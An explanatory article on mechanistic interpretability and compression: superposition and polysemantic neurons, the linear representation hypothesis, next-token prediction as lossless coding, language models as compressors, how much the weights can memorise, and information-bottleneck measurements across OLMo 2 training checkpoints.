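# Training as lossy compression and why concepts share neurons in neural networks

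## Neurons, features and directions

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its training text takes up far more room than the network does, so training works as a kind of lossy compression that keeps some information about the text in a shorter form and loses the rest. Researchers also find that a single neuron, the smallest unit of a layer, often responds to unrelated things, such as Korean text and academic citations. According to one leading account, the two facts are connected because a layer has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, and it fits them in by giving them overlapping codes. Whether this account is right matters a good deal to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network has learned by studying its internals.

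### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the list for each token as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the starting list plus everything that earlier layers have added. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention carries information from one token to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately, and what it adds to the stream x is

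W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here the matrix W₁ maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, the function σ acts on each number, and the matrix W₂ maps the result back to the stream's length. The terms b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neurons are the entries of the longer list after σ has acted.

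A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers the layer produces for one input, and the length of that list is the layer's width, m.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The simplest idea of how a feature could show up in an activation vector is that it adds a fixed vector of its own, its feature direction, in proportion to how strongly it is present. With d features of strengths f₁ to f_d and directions w₁ to w_d, the activation vector h is

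h = f₁·w₁ + f₂·w₂ + … + f_d·w_d

Suppose a layer has three neurons and represents two features. "The text is French" has the direction (2, 0, 1), and "the text is a question" has the direction (0, 1, 1). A French statement then produces (2, 0, 1), an English question produces (0, 1, 1), and a French question produces their sum, (2, 1, 2). The third neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Its value is 1 for both a French statement and an English question, so that value alone can't distinguish them. The layer as a whole still can, because the first neuron responds only to French and the second only to questions. This layer has more neurons than features, so a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence that a layer has too few neurons for its features.

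The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits it into two parts, that an activation vector breaks down into features people can understand independently and that each feature corresponds to a direction. A feature can be a very complicated function of the text, as long as the activation vector is a sum of the feature directions, each weighted by its feature's strength. The paper's main reason for expecting this is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature stored as a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would take several.

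Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, in which they work for some concepts. There is decent evidence for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activation vectors, and adding a direction to an activation vector can change a model's behaviour in the matching way. As evidence against the strong version, the survey lists features that interact nonlinearly and features that occupy several dimensions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports a different problem in an image classifier. When the researchers scaled up one layer's activation vector for a picture of a cougar without changing its direction, the network labelled the picture a cheetah. This should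 not happen if direction alone carries the meaning and length only the intensity. However, the wrong label was still a big cat, and Black and colleagues want to amend the directions view, not drop it.

### One neuron, a few, or all of them

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares options for how many neurons a concept should use. It uses an example that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989, in which on-off neurons have to represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen combinations.

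The most direct code gives every combination of color and shape its own neuron. This takes sixteen neurons, but it makes the code very flexible. The code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles.

At the other extreme, four neurons can represent all sixteen combinations, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. Each neuron is then part of the code for many objects. But a later neuron can't, in general, pick out "red" or "square" with a weighted sum, and when two objects appear at once, their codes get mixed up.

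An intermediate code represents each concept with a few neurons that it shares with other concepts. The concepts here are individual colours and shapes, not combinations such as green square. In Thorpe's version, green switches on neurons A and B, square switches on D and E, and a green square switches on all four. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. The direction "A plus B" therefore represents green, though no single neuron does.

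Olah distinguishes two things that people call "distributed representation". In composition, a network builds an object's code from the codes of its properties, so it can handle combinations that were not in its training data. In superposition, concepts share neurons to save space. The more states composition uses, the fewer are left for superposition. A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible states. If any subset of the features may occur together, each subset needs its own state, so the neurons can represent only m features. If no two features ever occur together, the neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ. Real features fall between these cases because only a few tend to be present at once, which leaves unused states that can represent other features.

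### Where the idea comes from

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representations, which use one unit for each entity, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. It argues for distributed representations by calculating how much information a unit carries. A unit that is on with probability p carries −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits, which is one bit if the unit is on half the time but only about 0.08 bits if it is on 1% of the time. A network with one unit per feature therefore leaves nearly all of its capacity unused when features are rare.

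Their remedy was coarse coding. Suppose the units have to record where a dot lies on a plane. Each unit covers a circular zone, the zones overlap, and the dot switches on every unit whose zone contains it. The set of active units locates the dot much more precisely than any single unit does. In a space of k dimensions, accuracy grows as n·rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific.

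Coarse coding works only when features are sparse. If several dots are close together, they fall into the same zones, and the pattern no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another. Hinton and colleagues also saw that overlap can help a network generalize. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, then training a network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions also shifts its output for gorillas. Between unrelated things, the same effect is called interference, an error in reading one feature caused by others whose codes overlap with it. Their coarse codes mostly let similar things share units, and they thought the scheme useful only where neighbouring features should have similar effects, whereas the neurons that puzzle researchers today respond to things that are not similar.

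The next piece of the story concerns words with several meanings. Word vectors are lists of numbers, usually a few hundred per word, that an algorithm computes from the company each word keeps. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector contains for a word like "tie", which can be clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening. Their answer was a weighted sum:

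v(tie) ≈ α₁·v(tie, clothing) + α₂·v(tie, match) + α₃·v(tie, fasten) + …

They proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that for a word with two senses each weight equals that sense's share of the word's occurrences. To test the prediction, they chose random pairs of unrelated words, replaced each pair with its own made-up word, computed that word's vector from the altered text, and compared it with the predicted sum. With GloVe, a standard method, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 for a thousand pairs and 0.77 for thirty thousand. The sum is a good approximation, but it becomes less accurate as more words are merged.

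Arora and colleagues then worked backwards from the word vectors, searching for a set of shared directions such that every word vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. They found about 2,000 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions such vectors normally have, and many had an evident topic. Unlike the activation vector h above, which mixes features present in the same input, the vector for "tie" mixes senses that occur in different sentences.

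### Real polysemantic neurons

The word "superposition" entered this discussion through work on image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (*Zoom In*, 2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of one classifier, InceptionV1. Many had a clear role, such as detecting curves or dog heads, but others did not. One of the unclear ones, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it as much as possible, they got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element, not even a subtle one such as a certain curve or gloss.

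One layer of the same network contains a neuron that detects only cars, by responding to wheels below windows. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network mixed cars with dogs after it had already separated them, which is hard to explain as a failure to tell the two apart. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still determine which one is present as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

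Language models have neurons like this too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also isolated a feature for Arabic script, which makes up just 0.13% of the training tokens, and found that no single neuron corresponds to it. The feature's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons. The neuron that matches it most closely, number 489, responds to many non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what it responds to. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are natural candidates for sharing neurons, because a passage is rarely in two languages.

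*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 post, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's output. The other 98% of neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic, since a short explanation also fails if a neuron has no pattern or has one that the explainer lacks a concept for.

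Mixed neurons make a computation harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them represents 25 possible relations between their meanings.

### When a single axis means something

Asking what a neuron means makes sense only if the neuron axes differ from any other set of axes, and in a transformer's residual stream they don't. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a three-dimensional example. A system encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If we replace these with (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), and adjust the matrices that read and write the vectors to match, the system's outputs stay exactly the same, but no single position means anything any more. Layers also read from and write to the residual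 stream through matrices, which can be adjusted in the same way, so there is no reason to expect its third number, say, to stand for anything.

The middle of an MLP is different, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the vector is first rotated by a quarter turn, it becomes (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −1), so the result depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align features with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

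Recent evidence suggests that the incentive has an effect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, match verbs to subjects ("the parents are", not "the parents is"). They scored every unit for its influence, kept the top scorers, froze the rest at their average values, and checked whether the preference for the right verb remained. With MLP neurons as the units, the set was about a hundred times smaller than with the MLP's outputs, which have no privileged basis. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons reproduced almost the whole effect. This is comparable to the result with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions, which many researchers adopted because they had given up on interpreting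 neurons. The result shows that calling neurons unreadable is too strong, but it doesn't show that those 200 neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron may help with verb agreement in these sentences and do something unrelated elsewhere.

### The superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis is that a layer of width m represents more than m features by giving them directions that overlap, usually only slightly. Because few features are present at once, interference from this overlap raises the loss less than leaving out the extra features would.

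If that is true, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because a network with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network has more features than neurons, as the three-neuron example showed. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. Barez and colleagues state that this explanation remains a hypothesis for large language models.

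Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this treats "cat plus car" the same as "cat" and misses what seems special about the properties that appear in network after network. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes properties a network has learned but people haven't discovered. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, may well rely on chemical regularities that no chemist has named. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues use the third, admit that it is slightly circular, and advise against settling on any definition too early.

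The choice of what to count as a feature affects the superposition hypothesis, because it determines whether a layer has more features than neurons. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose a layer has eight neurons, one for each of the four colours and four shapes. It has eight features and no superposition if the features are colours and shapes, but sixteen features in eight dimensions if they are combinations such as "green square".

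## Why predicting text is a form of compression

The superposition hypothesis applies only to a network that has more to represent than it has room for. We can expect this of a language model partly because training it to predict text is the same task as training it to compress that text, and the text is far larger than the model.

### What a token costs

Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. A code can use these probabilities by giving each possible token its own string of binary digits. No string may be the beginning of another, or a decoder couldn't tell where one token ends. This makes short strings scarce. The string 0 rules out every other string that starts with 0, which is half of them. A two-digit string rules out a quarter, and an n-digit string rules out 2⁻ⁿ. These shares can't add up to more than one. The probabilities add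 up to one as well, and the code that is shortest on average gives a token with probability q a share of exactly q. Setting 2⁻ⁿ = q gives the token's code length:

n = −log₂ q bits

Suppose a language model processes the text "The cat sat down". It assigns "The" a probability of 1/8, then, given the earlier words, "cat" 1/16, "sat" 1/4 and "down" 1/2. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the four tokens take 3, 4, 2 and 1 bits, ten in total. Stored as characters of eight bits each, the same text takes 128 bits. The probability of the whole text is 1/8 × 1/16 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/1024, and −log₂(1/1024) is also ten, because logarithms turn products into sums.

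The average here, 2.5 bits per token, is the training loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that developers compute it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results. They use natural logarithms, so the result is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the loss in the example is 1.73 nats. A lower loss on a text therefore means a shorter code for that text, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains.

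The technical name for this loss is cross-entropy. If tokens really occur with probabilities p and the model gives them probabilities q, the average cost is

H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

Suppose three tokens follow a certain phrase 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities needs 1.5 bits on average to encode the next token, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code can do better. A model that instead assigns them probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 needs 1.75 bits. Training can remove the extra 0.25 bits by correcting the probabilities, but it can't remove the 1.5 bits, which reflect how unpredictable the text is.

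### From predictions to a file

Giving each token its own string can waste space, because a string must have a whole number of digits. A token with a probability of 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but the shortest string is one bit long. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this by encoding the entire text as a single number between 0 and 1.

The encoder starts with the whole interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues in this way to the end. With one possible ordering of the vocabulary, the example runs like this (figures rounded to five places):

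| Token | Probability | Code length | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| cat | 1/16 | 4 bits | 0.53125 to 0.53906 |
| sat | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.53516 to 0.53711 |
| down | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.53516 to 0.53613 |

The last interval is 1/1024 wide. In binary, every number inside it begins 0.1000100100, so the file is the ten digits after the point.

To decode the file, a computer needs the same model. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 as the encoder did, finds that the number lies in the part for "The", and writes "The". It then runs the model on "The", divides that part, and finds "cat". It stops when it reaches an end marker or a stated length. The two computers must calculate identical probabilities, since a small rounding difference can make the decoder choose the wrong interval. The encoded text is generally less than two bits longer than the ideal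 length, which is −log₂ of the text's probability.

A bad model doesn't introduce mistakes into the decoded text. It only makes the file longer.

Any compressor also defines a predictor. If a program such as gzip uses few extra bits to encode a continuation of a text, the predictor gives that continuation a high probability.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, attached an arithmetic coder to existing language models and compared them with standard compression programs. They tested a gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of photographs, and audiobook recordings. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. PNG is an image format and FLAC is an audio format.

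| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |

Llama 2 compressed all three kinds of data better than every standard program, even though it could process only 2,048 bytes at a time. With the same limit, gzip's compressed size for Wikipedia rises to 48.1% of the original. Chinchilla 70B, a larger model, compressed images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. These models learned mostly from text, so they must pick up the regularities of a picture or a recording from the bytes they have just processed. Learning to predict text doesn't guarantee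 this ability, since the small transformer, which learned only from Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

The last column includes the model in the description length, because a decoder needs the model as well as the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2's weights take up 14 GB, which is 14 times the size of the 1 GB text being compressed. Its compressed file is smaller than LZMA2's by 14.1% of the original text's size, so it would have to compress roughly 100 GB of similar text before the savings covered the weights. The 3.2-million-parameter transformer has the best total for Wikipedia because its weights add only 0.7 percentage points. For a fixed amount of data, making the model bigger eventually increases the total, even if its predictions keep improving.

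The sender doesn't have to transmit the weights if sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them in the same way. The sender codes the first batch of text with its network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on that batch, so their networks are still identical for the next one. The length of the full message is the length of the training script plus the loss on each batch, measured before the networks train on it. Delétang and colleagues describe this method, called prequential coding, but did not use it because it requires training the network during both encoding and decoding. The method shows that a large model isn't necessarily a bad compressor of its own training text. If a model trains on its text only once, its losses during training add up to the length of such a code, apart from the script.

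Memorised text complicates all of these comparisons. Wikipedia was probably in Llama 2's training data, so part of Llama 2's result may be recall. This effect can be large. In *Llamazip*, Dréano, Molloy and Murphy (2025) built a compressor on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It made *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* 40 times smaller and *Frankenstein* 27 times smaller. It made three texts that appeared after the model's release, a fan-fiction novel and two academic books, only about 4 times smaller. Brotli, the best ordinary compression program they tried, made them about 3.5 times smaller.

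That narrow lead over brotli understates how well the model predicts, because Llamazip doesn't use arithmetic coding. It checks whether the model's top guess is right and, if not, stores the correct token in full. A token that the model ranked second with a probability of 0.4 would take 1.3 bits under arithmetic coding, but Llamazip still stores it in full. On the three new texts, Llamazip needed about 2.07 bits per character. Dréano and colleagues note that an earlier program, LLMZip, which stores the rank of the correct token, needed 0.84 on a text that was probably also new to its model.

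### Where the loss stands in 2026

A lower loss means better compression, so the losses of successive models show how well each one compresses text. Developers rarely publish these losses, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He proposes that developers use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

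GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. If all three losses were measured on the same tokens, a million tokens of the test data would compress to about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and 132 with the unreleased model. The test data is OpenAI's own code, which the models did not train on. Code is more repetitive than prose, so these losses are weak evidence of how well the models would do on Wikipedia.

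Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The cause of the bend is disputed. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, it coincides with OpenAI solving problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. If that is the cause, the drop is mostly delayed progress arriving at once, and it gives no reason to expect the new slope to continue. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a suspicion that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI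 may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. The tokenizer matters because the loss is an average per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one carries more information and takes more bits to encode, even if the compressed text stays the same size. Measuring bits per character would avoid this problem.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, shows that Anthropic's loss curve falls, as OpenAI's does.

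A better compressor is usually a more capable model, but the loss doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. In 2024, before developers put so much effort into training models to reason, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* found an almost linear relation between how well models compress text and their average benchmark scores. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the products improved a great deal. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, newer ones score higher. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that these models' capabilities at a fixed perplexity rise about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall.

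### What the weights can hold

All of the compression so far is lossless. The model and the file together restore every character, because the file uses extra bits to correct the model's bad predictions. How much of the training text remains in the weights without the file is a different question. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) set aside the work of Delétang and colleagues as a study of lossless compression and treat training itself as lossy compression, comparable to an MP3 file that leaves out frequencies most people can't hear. They measure the loss through the mutual information between text and representations.

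The same model can be used for lossy or lossless compression, depending on what the decoder receives. In *The Lossy Horizon*, Aghanya, Li and Wang (2025) delete the most predictable tokens from a text and have a language model fill the gaps. With BERT-base, this takes 2.74 bits per character to recover 98% of the characters. Storing a short correction wherever the model's first guess is wrong cuts that to 1.03 bits, because the method can then safely delete many more tokens. A language model doesn't have such corrections when it answers from memory.

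In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them by storing them, and their information content is known exactly. For example, a string of 64 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can encode that string in 500 bits, the other 204 bits must be in the weights. They added up these differences over the whole training set and repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. The total rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the added precision was not used to store the strings.

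Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, tested models on facts instead of random strings. They generated biographies of made-up people, with attributes such as birth date, birthplace, university and employer chosen at random from fixed lists. One person's attributes carry about 48 bits. From the model's loss on names and attributes, they calculated how many of those bits it had learned. It learned about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. These results are compatible with Morris's higher figure because this test counts only facts that the model can produce when given a name, not everything the weights might contain.

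OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good test case because its developers published its training data. It has about 7.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or 16 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. If that text compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Llama 2, to 8.9% of its size, it would take up 1.4 terabytes. The weights can hold 3.3 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, less than 1/400 of the compressed text, or 1.8 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter.

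Both capacity figures come from artificial data, and Morris's comes from models much smaller than OLMo, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights file is under 15 gigabytes, so even if every bit stored compressed text, about 99% of it would not fit. The share of the text that OLMo actually stores is probably far smaller than the capacity figures suggest, because OLMo went through most of its text only once, and Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 repetitions to reach 2 bits. Some of the capacity must also go to grammar and other general patterns, which help predict every text.

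This is a shortage of bits in the weights, whereas superposition is a response to a shortage of dimensions in a layer. A shortage of bits doesn't automatically lead to superposition, because a network trained on more text than it can store could learn only as many features as it has neurons, give each feature its own neuron, and drop everything else. That would also be lossy compression, but without overlap. The OLMo numbers imply that a model must leave things out, but whether it stores what it keeps in overlapping directions depends on how much interference the overlap causes and how much the additional features reduce the loss.

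### The blurry JPEG

The best-known description of lossy training is a 2023 *New Yorker* essay in which the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. He starts with a photocopier that printed wrong numbers on a floor plan. To save memory, the machine stored only one copy of image patches that it classed as similar, including the labels of three rooms. The printout was sharp, so the error was not obvious. Chiang suggests that a chatbot's false statements arise in a similar way, when the model fills in plausible text where the original has been lost.

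The comparison to lossy compression fits the weights alone well. OLMo's weights can't store most of its training data, and a model that has lost a detail still assigns probabilities to the next token, so it can produce a fluent guess.

The comparison to JPEG works less well for how the lost information is distributed. A JPEG applies the same procedure to every part of a picture, whereas a language model can keep one text nearly word for word and almost nothing of another. Llamazip could shrink *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* by a factor of 40 only because Llama 3 predicted long stretches of it correctly, probably in large part because a famous novel appears on the web many times.

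A JPEG of one picture also doesn't help compress a different one. Language models do compress texts that didn't exist when they were trained, so they must retain some patterns that carry over to new material. Chiang himself wrote that the best way to compress a million worked sums would be to learn arithmetic, and he took GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers as a sign that it hadn't. But according to overfeed.news, OpenAI's later models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. These models also received further training in reasoning, so pretraining doesn't fully explain the results, but a blurred copy of existing web pages would not contain new theorems.

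## What a language model keeps and discards during training

OLMo 2 7B loses nearly all the detail of its training text, but we can't tell from the size of its weights which details survive. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, so we might guess that it keeps whatever helps with prediction and discards the rest. Information theory can make this guess precise, and Conklin and colleagues used it to follow large language models through training. Their measurements show a pattern, but don't support their conclusion that the models come close to optimal compression.

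### Rate, distortion and relevance

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Shannon, is the mathematics of lossy compression. The rate is the number of bits that the compressed version keeps about the original, and the distortion is the error that remains after decoding. Each level of distortion has a lowest possible rate. To apply the theory, someone has to decide what counts as an error, and it isn't obvious which details of a web page a language model can safely discard.

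In 2000 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, which replaces this decision with the choice of a target. A good representation keeps the information that helps to predict the target and nothing else. Call the input X, the target Y and the representation Z. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that someone who knows Z saves, on average, when recording X. It is zero if Z is unrelated to X. The best representation makes this quantity as small as possible:

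I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

Conklin and colleagues call the first term complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. The positive number β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of expressivity is worth.

Suppose a model's training data contains only four contexts, all equally common: "a big", "a large", "they have" and "they've". A noun always follows the first two, and a participle always follows the last two. The model is trained to predict which kind of word comes next.

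| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate code for each context | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 − β |
| One code for "a big" and "a large", one for "they have" and "they've" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |
| One code for "a big" and "they have", one for "a large" and "they've" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| The same code for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The best choice is to use the same code for everything if β is below 1, and to merge only the contexts that mean the same if β is above 1. Separate codes for "big" and "large" are never best, however large β is, because distinguishing the two words takes an extra bit and doesn't improve prediction. Real text has clues of varying strength, and a larger β makes weaker clues worth keeping. In next-token prediction, this can mean retaining more of the context, according to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer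 Attention* (2026).

In a language model, X is the text so far, Y is the text that follows, and Z is an activation vector. The objective concerns what the activations retain about the text so far, not what the weights retain about the training text. The two are easy to confuse, and *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin's companion essay to the paper, switches between them. They are related because the weights determine the activations, but Conklin and colleagues measured only the activations.

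### Fitting, then compression

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the information bottleneck to neural networks in 2015. They predicted that training has a fitting phase, in which a layer gains information about the target, and a compression phase, in which it loses information about the input that doesn't help with the target. Two years later Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in a small classifier and argued that compression is why networks do well on data they weren't trained on.

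*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) remarks that the second phase is surprising because nothing in ordinary training explicitly encourages it. The cross-entropy loss rewards information about the next token but has no term that penalises information about the input. If networks compress anyway, something other than an explicit penalty must cause it.

### Measuring information in a large model

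Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred, but this method takes far too much memory in a large model. Conklin and colleagues instead used an estimator from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025).

1. Run the model on 10,000 samples of C4, a broad crawl of the web, each up to 512 tokens long. Record the activation vector for every token at every layer.
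2. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
3. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each vector and each reference point, divide by a small constant ε, and apply the softmax function, which turns the 100 results into positive shares that add up to one. The closest reference points get the largest shares.
5. Average the shares over all tokens. The entropy of this average, −Σ q log q, measures how widely the layer's vectors spread over different directions. Divide it by log 100, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and average over layers.
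6. Repeat step 5 for only those vectors that have the same label, for example the same input token. Average the results over all labels, weighting common labels more, and subtract this from the entropy in step 5. The difference is the estimate of mutual information.

A two-dimensional example with three reference points, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, illustrates the result. Suppose that ε is 0.5, the vector for "cat" always points to 0 degrees and the vector for "dog" always points to 120. The shares for the three points are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 for "cat", and 0.045, 0.91 and 0.045 for "dog". If the words are equally common, the average shares are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.045, with an entropy of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each word on its own has an entropy of 0.33. The mutual information is the difference, 0.44. If both vectors pointed the same way, the mutual information would be zero.

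The constant ε has to shrink as layers get wider, because random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular, so their cosines are close to zero. Without this correction, the vectors of wider models would look more evenly spread than those of narrower ones. For a layer of width m, ε is about 1/√(2m ln 100), or 0.0046 for the largest OLMo 2 model.

Choosing the labels is harder. Ideally, X would be all the preceding text and Y all the following text. Y would extend that far because later tokens can draw on an activation vector through attention, so their errors help train it. But most long contexts occur only once, which leaves no group of vectors to average in step 6. Conklin and colleagues therefore label each vector with only the last one, two, three or four tokens of its context as X, and the same number of following tokens as Y. Even four-token sequences are rare enough to make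 the estimates noisy.

One measure of how well a model compresses is its expressivity divided by its complexity, a ratio called "optimality". The bound is taken to be the line where the two are equal, so a ratio of 1 would be perfect.

### From OLMo's checkpoints to 47 models

The OLMo 2 models suit this work because their developers released checkpoints, copies of the weights from many points in training. With single tokens as labels, the 7B model matches the prediction. Expressivity and complexity first rise together. Around the time the loss starts to flatten, complexity begins a slow decline that takes up most of training, while expressivity holds steady. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with text from two other datasets, and with 50 reference points instead of 100.

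With three or four tokens as labels, expressivity falls as well. This fits the theory poorly, because compression is supposed to preserve information about the target. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the phrases before and after a point in a text are too similar for a model to compress one without the other. However, the loss, which directly measures how well the model predicts, does not get worse during this period, so the estimate may miss some of the information the model uses.

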